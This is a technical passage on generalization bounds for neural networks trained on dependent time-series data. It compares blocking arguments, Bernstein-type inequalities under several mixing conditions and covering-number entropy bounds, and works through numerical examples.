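Ziemann and colleagues trace the blocking technique to Bernstein's *Sur l'extension du théorème limite du calcul des probabilités* (1927), which extends the central limit theorem to sums of dependent quantities. In *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (1994), Yu coupled a dependent series with independent blocks to obtain bounds that hold uniformly over a class of functions.

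Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, brought the method to a standard tool of learning theory. They consider the largest gap in the class, sup_h (R(h) − R_n(h)), as a single function of the m independent blocks. For losses between 0 and 1, changing one block changes this function by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from sums to functions with this property, then bounds its deviation from its mean. To bound the mean, they pick one observation from each block, which gives m independent observations, and average over the possible positions within the block. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

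R(h) ≤ R_n(h) + Rad_m(H) + √( ln(2/δ′) / (2m) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(m − 1)·β(k)

Rad_m(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses in the class can correlate with m random signs. R_n(h) uses all n observations, but the other two terms depend on m = n/(2k).

The blocks need not be equal in length, and the series need not be stationary. *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008), the same two researchers' work on stable algorithms, alternates blocks of a and b observations, so the gaps can be shorter than the kept blocks. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) extend the bounds to non-stationary mixing series, and Barrera and Gobet's results do not need stationarity either.

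### How long should a block be?

For a single network, Hoeffding's inequality applied to m independent block averages gives the last term of the bound above, √( k·ln(2/δ′) / n ). This term grows with the block length k, but shortening the blocks raises the mixing penalty, which is about (n/k)·β(k) and must stay below δ. One reasonable rule is to take the smallest k that keeps the penalty at or below δ/2.

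Under exponential mixing, β(k) = e^(−bk), blocks of length k = ln(2n/δ)/b are always long enough. So k grows like log n, and the number of blocks grows like n/log n.

Under power-law mixing, β(k) = k^(−q), blocking adds n·k^(−(q+1)) to the failure probability. Setting this term equal to δ/2 gives k = (2n/δ)^(1/(q+1)), so for fixed δ the number of blocks is of order n^(q/(q+1)) and the width is of order n^(−q/(2q+2)). If the failure probability should shrink with n as fast as the width does, balancing √(k/n) and n·k^(−(q+1)) gives a number of blocks of order n^(2q/(2q+3)).

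The table applies the rule with δ = 0.05 to the good and bad spells, where β(k) = 0.9^k/2, and to a series with β(k) = k^(−2). The widths come from Hoeffding's inequality for a single network.

| n | Width if independent | k for β(k) = 0.9^k/2 | Width | k for β(k) = k^(−2) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 75 | 0.18 | 74 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 115 | 0.022 | 342 | 0.039 |
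| 100,000,000 | 0.00012 | 156 | 0.0026 | 1,588 | 0.0083 |

At 10,000 observations, the two series need almost the same block length k. With 10,000 times as much data, k roughly doubles under exponential mixing and grows more than twentyfold under the power law.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh work out the power-law case for kernel classifiers, whose complexity they bound by a multiple of √n/m. Balancing this against m·β(k) gives a number of blocks of order n^((2q+1)/(2q+4)), and their bound converges only for q > 1. The restriction arises because they sum a kernel quantity over all n observations, which produces the √n, although the complexity concerns only m of them. Summing over only those m observations makes the term a multiple of 1/√m. The balance then gives n^(2q/(2q+3)) again, and the bound converges for every q > 0.

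The theorem in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2026) lets the user choose any "effective sample size" between 1 and n, and it also covers unbounded data. A larger value shrinks the terms that measure the complexity of the class, but it shortens the time between observations treated as independent, which increases the term with β.

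Choosing k well requires knowing β(k), but *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) notes that it is often unknown and difficult to estimate. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) provides estimates for one family of processes, but its proofs also use Berbee's lemma and assume geometric ergodicity. Because the demand forecaster's inputs overlap, its blocks are 24 observations longer than they would be if chosen from β(k) for demand alone.

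### Hoeffding or Bernstein on the blocks

A width of 0.18 for 10,000 observations is poor, and dependence explains only part of it. In the example of good and bad spells, the true 95% point of R(h) − R_n(h) is about 0.036 by the normal approximation. Most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of a block average. An average of k losses between 0 and 1 can still range from 0 to 1, even when the losses are independent and the average hardly varies. So n/k replaces n whether or not the data are dependent, and the width grows by a factor of √k.

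Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the block sum instead. Write s² for this variance and L for ln(2/δ′). Applied to m = n/(2k) block averages, the inequality gives

R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √( 4·(s²/k)·L / n ) + 2k·L / (3n)

As k grows, s²/k tends to the long-run variance σ², so the main term contains the true variance with no extra factor of k. The block length multiplies only the range term, which falls like 1/n. Ziemann and colleagues use an inequality of this form, with slightly different constants, to motivate their work.

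The next table compares the two inequalities for n = 10,000, k = 75 and δ = 0.05. Every row sets aside 0.025 for the mixing term and uses a variance of 0.25 for a single loss.

| Losses | Variance of a block average | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0033 | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Good and bad spells, r = 0.9 | 0.055 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| One value per block, repeated 75 times | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

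Hoeffding's inequality gives every series the same width, the one required for the worst series. Bernstein's inequality gives a slightly wider bound for the repeated values, but a bound only a quarter as wide in the first row.

Blocking widens the bound even for the independent losses in that row, from 0.012 to 0.043. About half of the 0.043 comes from the range term. For independent losses with variance v, the main term is larger than the range term when L is below 9nv/k². Here that limit is 4 and L is 4.4. (Ziemann and colleagues print the corresponding condition with k instead of k², but equating their two terms gives k².) With a million observations and k = 115, the limit is 170, and the range term hardly matters.

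Barrera and Gobet also split the data into k interleaved subsequences, such as observations 1, k + 1, 2k + 1, ..., but this method loses the advantage. Berbee's lemma replaces the observations within each subsequence with independent ones, so inequalities for single observations apply unchanged. But each subsequence has only n/k members, and their average has variance kv/n. The bound controls each subsequence separately, so it does not benefit from the lower variance of the average over all k, and even Bernstein's inequality loses a factor of k in the main term. The mixing term also rises from about (n/k)·β(k) to n·β(k), because every observation needs its own replacement.

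Under power-law mixing with q > 1, Bernstein's inequality gives a faster rate than Hoeffding's. The long-run variance is finite, so Bernstein's main term is of order n^(−1/2), and its range term is smaller, of order k/n = n^(−q/(q+1)). Hoeffding's inequality on the same blocks gives only n^(−q/(2q+2)). For example, with β(k) = k^(−2), 100 million observations and losses between 0 and 1, the mixing bound on covariances limits σ² to 1.9, and Bernstein's width is at most 0.0006, compared with 0.0083 in the earlier table. The n^(−1/2) rate also holds uniformly over some function classes. Arcones and Yu (1994), in *Central limit theorems for empirical and U-processes of stationary mixing sequences*, prove a uniform central limit theorem for bounded Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) classes when β(k) falls like k^(−r) for some r > 1. The covering numbers of these classes grow roughly like a power of 1/ε.

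### Why the block length can return for a whole class

Let E be the entropy of a class, the logarithm of its covering number. A union bound over the cover adds E to L, so the two terms become roughly √(σ²·E/n) and k·E/n. If a slow rate is enough, k has little effect on the bound once n is large compared with k²·E, because the first term then dominates.

A fast rate relies on the variance condition, under which a network with excess risk x has a loss difference whose second moment is at most a constant times x. If we ignore constants and suppose for now that the long-run variance is also of order x, the main term is √(x·E/n). A network whose excess risk exceeds this term cannot have a lower empirical risk than the best predictor, so the main term alone gives a bound of x = E/n, the solution of x = √(x·E/n). For independent data without blocks, the range term is also E/n, so the bound remains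 of that order. With blocks, the range term is k·E/n, and so is the bound. With E = 20, n = 10,000 and k = 75, the bound is 0.15 instead of 0.002, which is worse than the √(E/n) = 0.045 that a slow rate would give.

The main term can also be larger than for independent data. For a loss difference with second moment v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the variance of a block sum only by k²·v, so s²/k may be as large as k·v. Exponential mixing improves this bound to order v·log(1/v), as it does for the long-run variance, and summable ρ-mixing coefficients remove the logarithm.

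Under exponential mixing, k is of order log n, so the rate worsens only mildly. For the squared error, Barrera and Gobet report a rate of roughly log n/n, whereas an argument based on McDiarmid's inequality gives 1/√n. The constant still matters, because k is also proportional to how long dependence in the series takes to fade. Ziemann and colleagues keep k out of the leading term for classes in which a small second moment forces the higher moments to be small too.

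### Series that blocking cannot handle

The method requires β(k) to be small, but for the process of binary digits β(k) = 1 for every k. Each value contains the entire past, so a block independent of the past differs from the original block with probability one. Replacing even one block therefore raises the bound on the failure probability to at least 1. Berbee's lemma also doesn't help with series that are α-mixing or ρ-mixing but not β-mixing.

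A weaker kind of coupling may still work. *Empirical central limit theorem for cluster functionals without mixing* (2015) couples even and odd blocks of processes that need not be mixing. For the binary digits, we can replace all bits older than the k steps before each kept block with fresh random bits. The new blocks share no bits, so they are independent, and every value moves by at most 2^(−k). A loss with Lipschitz constant Λ then changes by at most Λ·2^(−k), which is less than 0.000003 for Λ = 2,500 and k = 30. This change widens the bound instead of raising the failure probability. It can be larger for steeper networks, so keeping it small requires k to grow like log₂ Λ, which for deep networks can be proportional to the depth or larger.

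Slow decay is a problem even for β-mixing series. If β(k) = k^(−1/2), a million observations with δ = 0.05 require blocks of about 117,000 observations, which leaves four odd and four even blocks. Hoeffding's width is then 0.74. Bernstein's inequality still gives a rate as n grows. If β(k) = k^(−q) with q < 1, the mixing bound on covariances limits s²/k to order k^(1−q). Choosing k of order n^(1/(q+1)) then makes both terms in Bernstein's bound of order n^(−q/(q+1)). This matches the rate that Yu proves uniformly over VC classes when the mixing coefficients fall slightly faster than k^(−q).

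For q = 1/2 the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the width takes eight times as much data instead of four. Deb and Mukherjee obtain the same exponent for bounded classes whose entropy at radius ε grows like ε^(−a) with a < (1 + q)/q. They measure entropy by brackets, which are pairs of functions that enclose the members of the class. For larger a, the complexity of the class slows learning more than the dependence does, and their bound on the largest gap is of order n^(−1/a), as for independent data. At q = 1/2 the change happens at a = 3.

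## Which exponential inequalities hold directly for dependent sums?

Blocking multiplies the range term of Bernstein's inequality by the block length and adds a mixing term to the failure probability. Several inequalities avoid this by bounding the moment generating function of the dependent sum itself.

Fix a network h in advance and let U_t be R(h) minus the loss at time t. Suppose |U_t| ≤ M, and write v for the variance of U_t and σ² for its long-run variance. Most of the inequalities then have the form

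P(R(h) − R_n(h) ≥ ε) ≤ C · exp( −nε² / (V + Kε) )

where V is the variance term and Kε is the range term. With L = ln(C/δ), this means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √(V·L/n) + K·L/n

The variance term dominates for deviations ε below V/K. The table lists V and K for each kind of dependence, and the text below it explains the constants.

| Data | V | K |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2v | 2M/3 |
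| Exponential α-mixing | C₁·(σ₊² + M²/n) | C₁·M·(log n)² |
| φ-mixing | 32·c_φ·v | 8·c_φ·M |
| Reversible Markov chain with spectral gap γ | 2σ² + 1.6v | 10M/γ |
| Markov chain with pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps | about 8v/γ_ps | 20M/γ_ps |
| Subexponential α-mixing, m blocks | 2v·n/m | (2M/3)·n/m |
| Geometric C-mixing with exponent r | 8v·(log n)^(2/r) | (8M/3)·(log n)^(2/r) |

### Exponential α-mixing

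The second row is a theorem of Merlevède and colleagues for series with α(k) ≤ e^(−2ck). Here σ₊² is the long-run variance with every covariance replaced by its absolute value, so it equals σ² if no covariance is negative. The factor (log n)² multiplies only the range term, so for large n the width is about √(C₁·σ₊²·L/n), with no logarithm of n. The constant C₁ depends only on c, but the theorem doesn't give its value, so we can use the theorem to find rates but not numerical widths.

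The proof bounds E[e^(tS)] for the sum S over a stretch of A observations. It cuts the stretch into two pieces separated by a gap of g observations. Under α-mixing, the covariance of the two exponentials is at most 4α(g) times the product of their largest values, which can reach e^(tMA). The gap must therefore be proportional to tMA, so shorter pieces need shorter gaps. If every gap were as long as the first, the gaps would use up the data after a few more cuts.

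Merlevède and colleagues therefore place the gaps as in the construction of a Cantor set. They remove a fraction ln 2/(2·ln A) of the stretch from its middle, then the same fraction from the middle of each remaining piece, and so on for at most log₂ A rounds. This leaves at least half of the observations. For t up to order 1/(M·log A), each gap is long enough that the logarithm of the moment generating function of the sum over both pieces beside it is at most the sum of the logarithms for the two pieces, plus a very small error.

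The cutting stops at pieces of length proportional to 1/(tM)². Within each piece, alternating blocks of length about 1/(tM) are enough. Since t times a block sum is at most a constant, the exponential can be expanded to second order, which introduces the variance. Together, the pieces contribute at most about 6.2·t²·σ₊²·A.

The same procedure is then applied to the series of removed observations, and repeated until only a bounded number remain. Combining the rounds adds up their standard deviations and their range factors. The standard deviations shrink by a factor of about √2 per round, so their sum is a constant times σ₊·√n. Each range factor is at most of order M·log n, where the logarithm comes from the size of the gaps, and there are about log n rounds, so the range factors sum to at most order M·(log n)².

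Stopping after about log log n rounds and bounding the rest crudely gives a second version, with K of order M·log n·log log n. Its variance term is of order M², so a small variance no longer tightens the bound. For Markov chains with exponential α-mixing, Merlevède and colleagues quote a result by Adamczak (2008) that has σ² in the variance term and a single log n in the range term.

### φ-mixing and Markov chains

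Samson (2000) obtained an inequality without any logarithm under φ-mixing. The table gives the version restated in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (Hang, Feng and colleagues, 2016), with c_φ = √φ(1) + √φ(2) + …. This constant can't be right as printed, because it omits a contribution from lag 0. For independent losses every φ(k) is zero, so c_φ would be zero and the inequality would rule out any positive deviation. Kengne and Wade repeat the formula. The omission matters less for strongly dependent data, because the other lags dominate the sum.

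For Markov chains, Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, gives explicit constants. Let P be the operator that turns a function f into its one-step forecast, (Pf)(x) = E[f(X_1) given X_0 = x], and let P* be the same operator for the chain run backwards in time. A chain is reversible if P* = P. Its spectral gap γ is then one minus the largest value in the spectrum of P apart from the eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the constant functions. For other chains, Paulin defines the pseudo-spectral gap

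γ_ps = max over k ≥ 1 of (spectral gap of (P*)^k P^k) / k

The pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps can be defined equivalently through the ρ-mixing coefficients. For a Markov chain, ρ(k) is the largest possible ratio of the standard deviation of a function's k-step forecast to that of the function itself. The spectral gap of (P*)^k P^k is 1 − ρ(k)², so γ_ps is the largest value of (1 − ρ(k)²)/k over k ≥ 1.

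For the good and bad spells with r = 0.9, γ is 0.1 and γ_ps is 0.19. The widths below are for 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Width |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.036 |
| Paulin, reversible chains | 0.062 |
| Paulin, pseudo-spectral gap | 0.065 |
| Bernstein's inequality on blocks | 0.11 |
| Samson's inequality, without the missing term | 0.185 |

The variance term for reversible chains is close to the best possible, because the central limit theorem requires it to be at least 2σ². Paulin's original proof was incomplete for general state spaces. The corrected theorem for reversible chains needs an extra M in the sum unless n is even or the state space is finite.

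The two conditions also cover different series. The Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9 has φ(k) = 1 for every k, so Samson's constant is infinite, but the chain is reversible with gap 0.1. The series of runs with random lengths has ρ(k) = 1 for every k. A Markov chain that generates it therefore has γ_ps = 0. Of the inequalities given so far, only those for exponential α-mixing apply to this series.

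Overlapping inputs make the pseudo-spectral gap small as well. The pair (X_t, Y_t) is a window of 25 values, which shares at least one value with the window k hours later for k up to 24. Even if demand were independent from hour to hour, ρ(k) would therefore be 1 up to lag 24 and 0 at lag 25, which gives γ_ps = 1/25 and V of about 200v. This V is far larger than necessary for most losses, but a loss that depends on the sum of the 25 values can have 2σ² = 50v.

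### Slower α-mixing

Modha and Masry (1996) proved an inequality for mixing coefficients that satisfy α(k) ≤ c·exp(−b·k^r) for any r > 0. As Hang and colleagues restate it, the inequality is Bernstein's with n replaced by m, the number of blocks of length about (8n/b)^(1/(r+1)). So m is of order n^(r/(r+1)), and the variance term contains v but no covariances.

All the constants are explicit, but they can be large. The good and bad spells have r = 1 and b = 0.105, so a million observations form blocks of 8,714, and m is 114. The average loss over the same million observations has the same variance as an average over about 52,600 independent ones.

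For r < 1, Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *A Bernstein type inequality and moderate deviations for weakly dependent sequences*, keep n in the variance term. For losses with |U_t| ≤ 1 and x = nε, their bound is the sum of three terms:

exp( −x² / (C₂·(1 + n·σ₊²)) )

n · exp( −x^r / C₃ )

exp( −(x²/(C₄·n)) · exp( x^(r(1−r)) / (C₅·(log x)^r) ) )

The third term is much smaller than the first for large x. The second term reflects real behavior of such series, in which the same loss can repeat for x steps with probability roughly exp(−x^r) and move the sum by an amount of order x. This term adds an amount of order (L + log n)^(1/r)/n to the width. For r = 1/2 and fixed δ, the added amount is of order (log n)²/n, so the width is still of order n^(−1/2). The inequality of Modha and Masry gives a larger width here, of order n^(−1/6).

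### C-mixing

The process of binary digits is not α-mixing, so none of these inequalities apply to it. Hang and Steinwart (2015), in *A Bernstein-type Inequality for Some Mixing Processes and Dynamical Systems*, prove one under a weaker condition. Choose a measure of roughness ‖f‖ for functions of a single observation, such as the Lipschitz constant or the total variation. The C-mixing coefficient φ_C(k) is the largest value of

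E[g·f(Z_k)] − E[g]·E[f(Z_k)]

over all functions g of the past with E|g| ≤ 1 and all f with sup|f| + ‖f‖ ≤ 1. If ‖f‖ = 0 for every f, C-mixing reduces to φ-mixing. Geometric C-mixing means that φ_C(k) ≤ c·exp(−b·k^r).

For the process of binary digits, the earlier coupling argument works from any fixed starting point, and the average distance from that point to an independent uniform point is at most 1/2. The process is therefore geometrically C-mixing for the Lipschitz constant, with c = 1/2, b = ln 2 and r = 1. Backwards in time, the process follows the deterministic map that doubles a number and drops the integer part. The theorem also covers this reversed process and many other chaotic dynamical systems.

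The Lipschitz constant Λ of the loss does not appear in V or K, but it determines when the inequality starts to hold. Among other conditions, n must satisfy

n² ≥ 808·c·(3Λ + M)/M and n ≥ e^(3/b)

For the binary digits with M = 1 and Λ = 2,500, the first condition requires 1,741 observations. With Λ = 10^17, the value for ten hidden layers of width 50, it requires about 11 billion. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because the variance of the majority network's average loss does not tend to zero if the network uses as many digits as there are observations.

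The second condition can also be severe. The good and bad spells have b = 0.105, so e^(3/b) is about 2 × 10^12. (One can describe the same decay with a smaller r and a larger b, which lowers this threshold but raises the power of the logarithm.)

### Weak dependence

The inequality of Doukhan and Neumann does not have the form in the table. Diop and Kengne use it in this version:

P(R(h) − R_n(h) > ε) ≤ exp( −(n²ε²/2) / (A_n + B_n^(1/(μ+2)) · (nε)^((2μ+3)/(μ+2))) )

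A_n is any upper bound on the variance of the summed losses, such as those derived from covariances earlier. The number μ measures how slowly dependence fades. It comes from the assumption that

Σ_j (j + 1)^k · ε(j) ≤ L_1 · L_2^k · (k!)^μ for every k ≥ 0

Exponential decay gives μ = 1, and decay like exp(−b·j^r) gives μ = 1/r. The remaining constant is B_n = 2M·L_2·max(2^(4+μ)·n·M²·L_1/A_n, 1), where M now bounds the losses themselves.

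If A_n grows in proportion to n, then B_n is bounded and the variance term dominates for ε up to order n^(−(μ+1)/(2μ+3)), which is n^(−2/5) for μ = 1. Beyond that point the bound is at most

exp( −¼ · (nε/B_n)^(1/(μ+2)) )

For fixed ε and μ = 1, the exponent grows only like n^(1/3), whereas the exponent in Bernstein's inequality grows like n. The range term in the width is B_n·(4L)^(μ+2)/n, which contains L³ when μ = 1. This matters for large classes because the union bound makes L large.

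For the process of binary digits used earlier, with losses between 0 and 1 that are not too steep, L_1 = 2/3, L_2 = 2 and μ = 1, and the variance bound of Diop and Kengne gives A_n = 2.67n and B_n = 32. With a million observations, the two terms in the denominator are equal at ε = 0.0036, where the bound on the probability is still 0.30. The variance term dominates only below this ε, where the bound is of little use. For δ = 0.05 the width is 0.011, about nine times Hoeffding's width for independent data. At this δ, the variance term dominates only from about 95 million observations.

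A small variance also helps less here than in Bernstein's inequality. Lowering A_n raises B_n, and the two terms balance when A_n is of order n^(2/3), ignoring powers of L. Even a loss with zero variance therefore gets a width of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n.

Kevei and Mason (2011), in *A note on a maximal Bernstein inequality*, consider bounds of the form exp(−a·x²/(n + b·x^q)) with 0 < q < 2, up to a constant factor. Both this inequality and that of Merlevède and colleagues for exponential α-mixing can be written this way, although the variance is then absorbed into the constants. If such a bound holds for the sum over every block of consecutive terms, it also holds for the largest of the first n partial sums, with a slightly smaller a and a larger constant factor.

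Power-law decay of ε(j) violates the assumption, because the sum is infinite for large k. Diop and Kengne state a separate inequality for ε(j) of order j^(−2). The right-hand side of this inequality falls exponentially in n for a single predictor, a fixed ε and summable covariances.

A simple series is a counterexample to this inequality. In each hour, independently of all others, a calm spell lasting at least j hours begins with probability 0.1·j^(−5), for every j ≥ 1. The loss is 0 while any spell lasts and 1 otherwise, so the risk is about 0.9. Only spells that begin by time 0 and last beyond time k can make the losses after time k depend on those up to time 0. Replacing these spells with independent copies shows that β(k) ≤ 0.05·k^(−4), which decays faster than the assumptions require. With probability at least 0.1·n^(−5), the spell that begins in the first hour covers the whole sample,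 and the empirical risk is then 0, about 0.9 below the risk. The inequality cannot hold as stated, because this probability exceeds any exponential bound once n is large enough.

Diop and Kengne use it to derive a learning rate of n^(−s/(2s+2d)) for functions of d inputs with smoothness s. Their proof takes a union bound over a very large cover, which requires exponentially small probabilities, so the rate needs a different proof under power-law decay. Blocking can still be used for this series because the mixing term in the blocking bound does not grow with the size of the class.

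### One number for both terms

Kengne and Wade do not choose among these inequalities. They assume that the data satisfy a generalised Bernstein inequality, which they take from Hang and colleagues. For n at least n_0,

P(R(h) − R_n(h) ≥ ε) ≤ C · exp( −ε²·φ(n) / (c₁·v + c₂·M·ε) )

The function φ(n) is the effective sample size and is unrelated to the mixing coefficient φ(k). All their results about networks then depend on the data through φ(n) and constants. The table gives the values of φ(n), with natural logarithms.

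| Dependence | φ(n) | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | n | 1,000,000 |
| φ-mixing, c_φ finite | n | 1,000,000 |
| Exponential α-mixing, Markov chain | n/log n | 72,382 |
| Exponential α-mixing | n/(log n)² | 5,239 |
| Subexponential α-mixing, r = 1/2 | n^(r/(r+1)) | 100 |
| Geometric C-mixing, r = 1 | n/(log n)^(2/r) | 5,239 |
| Geometric C-mixing, r = 1/2 | n/(log n)^(2/r) | 27 |
| Polynomial C-mixing, r = 5 | n^((r−2)/(r+1)) | 1,000 |

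Polynomial C-mixing means φ_C(k) ≤ c·k^(−r), and the formula requires r > 2. When r = 1/2 in both the geometric and subexponential cases, geometric C-mixing has the better rate, but its φ(n) is larger only from about 24 million observations.

These values omit the constants c₁ and c₂, which can matter more than the logarithms. The good and bad spells are φ-mixing, so φ(n) is a million. But V is at least 418v, compared with 2v for independent data, so the million observations count as at most 4,800 independent ones in Samson's inequality.

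Using a single effective sample size φ(n) for both terms applies the range term's penalty to the variance term. Under exponential α-mixing, the variance term needs only the long-run variance, but φ(n) = n/(log n)² multiplies v by (log n)², which is 191 at a million observations. The actual inflation factor for the spells is 19. With δ = 0.05 and unspecified constants set to one, separate terms give a width of 0.0041, while the single φ(n) gives 0.012. Under subexponential mixing with r = 1/2, the variance term loses a power of n. At a million observations φ(n) is 100, whereas with separate tail terms the sample size in the variance term remains a million.

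The starting point n_0 can also depend on the network. Kengne and Wade require only that it not depend on ε. For exponential α-mixing, Hang and colleagues obtain an n_0 that grows as v shrinks, because (log n)² must exceed the ratio of the long-run variance to v. This dependence on v can be avoided when v is at least M²/n, because exponential mixing limits the long-run variance to order v·log(M²/v), which is then at most of order v·log n.

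The problem is harder for C-mixing data because n_0 grows like the square root of the Lipschitz constant. For the network classes used by Kengne and Wade and by Kengne alone, the available bound on that constant is exp(const·(log n)²), whose square root eventually exceeds n. So Hang and Steinwart's theorem does not establish the assumption for every network in such a class, unless the data are also φ-mixing or the networks satisfy a separate Lipschitz bound.

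## How does the size of the network class enter the bound?

A cover extends a tail bound for one fixed network to the whole class, including the trained network. Let the balls of the cover have radius u and centres h_1, h_2, …, and let K_ℓ again limit how fast the loss changes with the prediction. The gap R − R_n of any network then differs by at most 2K_ℓ·u from the gap at its nearest centre, so adding the probabilities over the centres gives

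P(sup_h (R(h) − R_n(h)) > ε) ≤ e^(E(u)) · max_j P(R(h_j) − R_n(h_j) > ε − 2K_ℓ·u)

where E(u) is the entropy of the class at radius u.

Any of the exponential inequalities for dependent sums can be used on the right-hand side, as long as its constants hold for every centre. The variance constant may grow with the networks, as in the majority network example. The centres must be fixed before the data are seen, so the distance between two networks is defined as their largest difference over all inputs, which makes a cover valid for every sample. A cover that only matches networks on the observed inputs can be much smaller, but it changes with the sample, and the standard method for handling this relies on independence.

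With a tail bound of the form C·exp(−nε²/(V + Kε)), every network in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R_n(h) ≤ √( V·(E(u) + ln(C/δ)) / n ) + K·(E(u) + ln(C/δ)) / n + 2K_ℓ·u

For large n and small u, the first term dominates. If V is a multiple of the long-run variance σ², the width is then roughly √(σ²·E/n).

### The entropy of a network class

For the class H(L, N, B, F, S), Kengne and Wade use a bound from Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Smooth function approximation by deep neural networks with general activation functions*:

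E(u) ≤ 2L(S + 1) · ln( C_σ · L · (N + 1) · max(B, 1) / u )

C_σ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function and equals 1 for max(x, 0). The number of inputs does not appear in the bound, so N should be at least that large.

The factors come from rounding the weights. Take a network with inputs between 0 and 1 and change every weight by at most τ. Each layer passes on the errors of the layers before it, enlarged by a factor of up to N·B, and adds an error of its own. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, bound the resulting change in the output by

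(L + 1) · (N + 1)^(L+1) · B^L · τ

for L hidden layers and B ≥ 1. To keep this below u, τ has to be exponentially small in the depth. Each non-zero weight then needs about B/τ possible values, and the logarithm of that number is

(L + 1)·ln((N + 1)B) + ln((L + 1)/u)

The entropy is proportional to the number of non-zero weights, S, and to the depth, L. It depends only logarithmically on the width, weight size and radius. Choosing which of the network's T weights are non-zero adds about ln(T/S) + 1 per non-zero weight.

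Is the factor L only a result of crude rounding? For fully connected networks with bounded weights it is not. Ou and Bölcskei prove upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor, provided that width and depth are at least 60. Both are multiples of

N²L · ( L·log((N + 1)B) + log(1/u) )

A fully connected network has about N²L weights, so at a moderate radius its entropy grows with the square of its depth L. Ohn and Kim's formula is loose only at small radii u, because it also multiplies log(1/u) by L.

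Counting weights slightly overstates the size of the class, since different weights can produce the same function. With the activation max(x, 0), we can double all the incoming weights of a unit and halve its outgoing ones, or swap two units in a layer, without changing any output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) shows that for a fixed architecture with H hidden units, the covering number grows at the same rate as u^(−(S−H)) as u shrinks. Accounting for swaps divides the paper's upper bound by the number of possible orderings of the units.

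For wide networks, the symmetries reduce the entropy bound only slightly. The demand forecaster with two hidden layers of 50 units has 3,851 parameters. At u = 0.002, with inputs between 0 and 1 and B = 1, Deng and colleagues' bound on the entropy is about 88,000, while Ohn and Kim's formula gives 167,000. The symmetries account for only about 2,700 of the difference, and the rest comes from more careful counting.

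### How many observations does a deviation of 0.1 take?

Take a class with L = 5, N = 100, S = 1,000 and B = 1, losses between 0 and 1, K_ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Suppose we want the gap to stay below 0.1 for every network. Kengne and Wade give half of the deviation to the distance from the nearest centre, which means u = ε/4 = 0.025. The entropy formula then gives

E ≤ 2 × 5 × 1,001 × ln(5 × 101 / 0.025) ≈ 99,200

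The empirical risk at each centre must be within 0.05 of its expected risk. For independent losses, Hoeffding's inequality requires (E + ln 20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 20 million, observations. If dependence raises the upper bound on the long-run variance from 0.25 to 4.75, the variance term alone requires 19 times as many observations.

Choosing a smaller radius is better than splitting the deviation equally, because it raises the entropy only logarithmically and leaves more of the deviation to the centres.

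| Entropy estimate | u | Entropy | n, independent | n, variance inflated 19 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohn and Kim's formula, equal split | 0.025 | 99,200 | 20 million | 377 million |
| Ohn and Kim's formula, best radius | 0.002 | 124,500 | 6.8 million | 128 million |
| Rounding, counted directly for 24 inputs | 0.002 | 40,500 | 2.2 million | 42 million |

The last column leaves out the range term. If the data form a reversible Markov chain with spectral gap 0.1, the inflation factor is at most 19 for every function of the chain, so the variance bound holds for the whole class. Paulin's inequality for such chains then requires about 263 million observations in the second row instead of 128 million.

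With a year of hourly demand data, even the direct count gives a width above 1, which is useless when losses lie between 0 and 1. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes covering bounds over a fixed set of weights as vacuous for deep learning in general.

Depth and S affect the first entropy in the table much more than width does. Doubling the width from 100 to 200 raises the entropy by 7%, while doubling S doubles it and doubling the depth slightly more than doubles it.

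The set of possible inputs can matter even more. In one simulation by Kengne and Wade, the series takes only the values −1 and 1, and a network with two hidden layers of 16 units each, and 321 parameters in total, predicts Y_t from Y_{t−1} alone. If its weights are at most 1, the formula gives an entropy of about 9,600 at u = 0.02. With 2,000 independent observations, the width would be 3.1, although the loss lies between 0 and 2.

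But this network receives only two different inputs, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a cover with 50 × 50 = 2,500 centres is enough. The entropy is then 7.8, and the width falls to 0.14. In 500 repetitions at each sample size, the estimated excess risk approached zero as n grew from 200 to 2,000. The bound based on the number of weights could not have been used to predict this, but the bound based on the two inputs is at least small enough to be useful.

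### A rate that does not mention the network

Kengne and Wade's 2023 paper contains two theorems for a fixed class of networks and weakly dependent data. Theorem 4.2 assumes that dependence decays roughly exponentially, with the constant μ from Doukhan and Neumann's inequality. For any p > 2 and large enough n, it bounds R(ĥ) − R_n(ĥ) by 2M·n^(−1/(p(μ+2))) with probability at least 1 − δ. For μ = 1 and p near 2, this is close to n^(−1/6). Theorem 4.3 assumes only that the coefficients fall like k^(−γ) with γ > 3, yet its bound is smaller, at 2M·n^(−1/p), which is close to n^(−1/2) for p near 2. In both theorems, the estimation error is at most the theorem's bound plus a term for the best network in the class.

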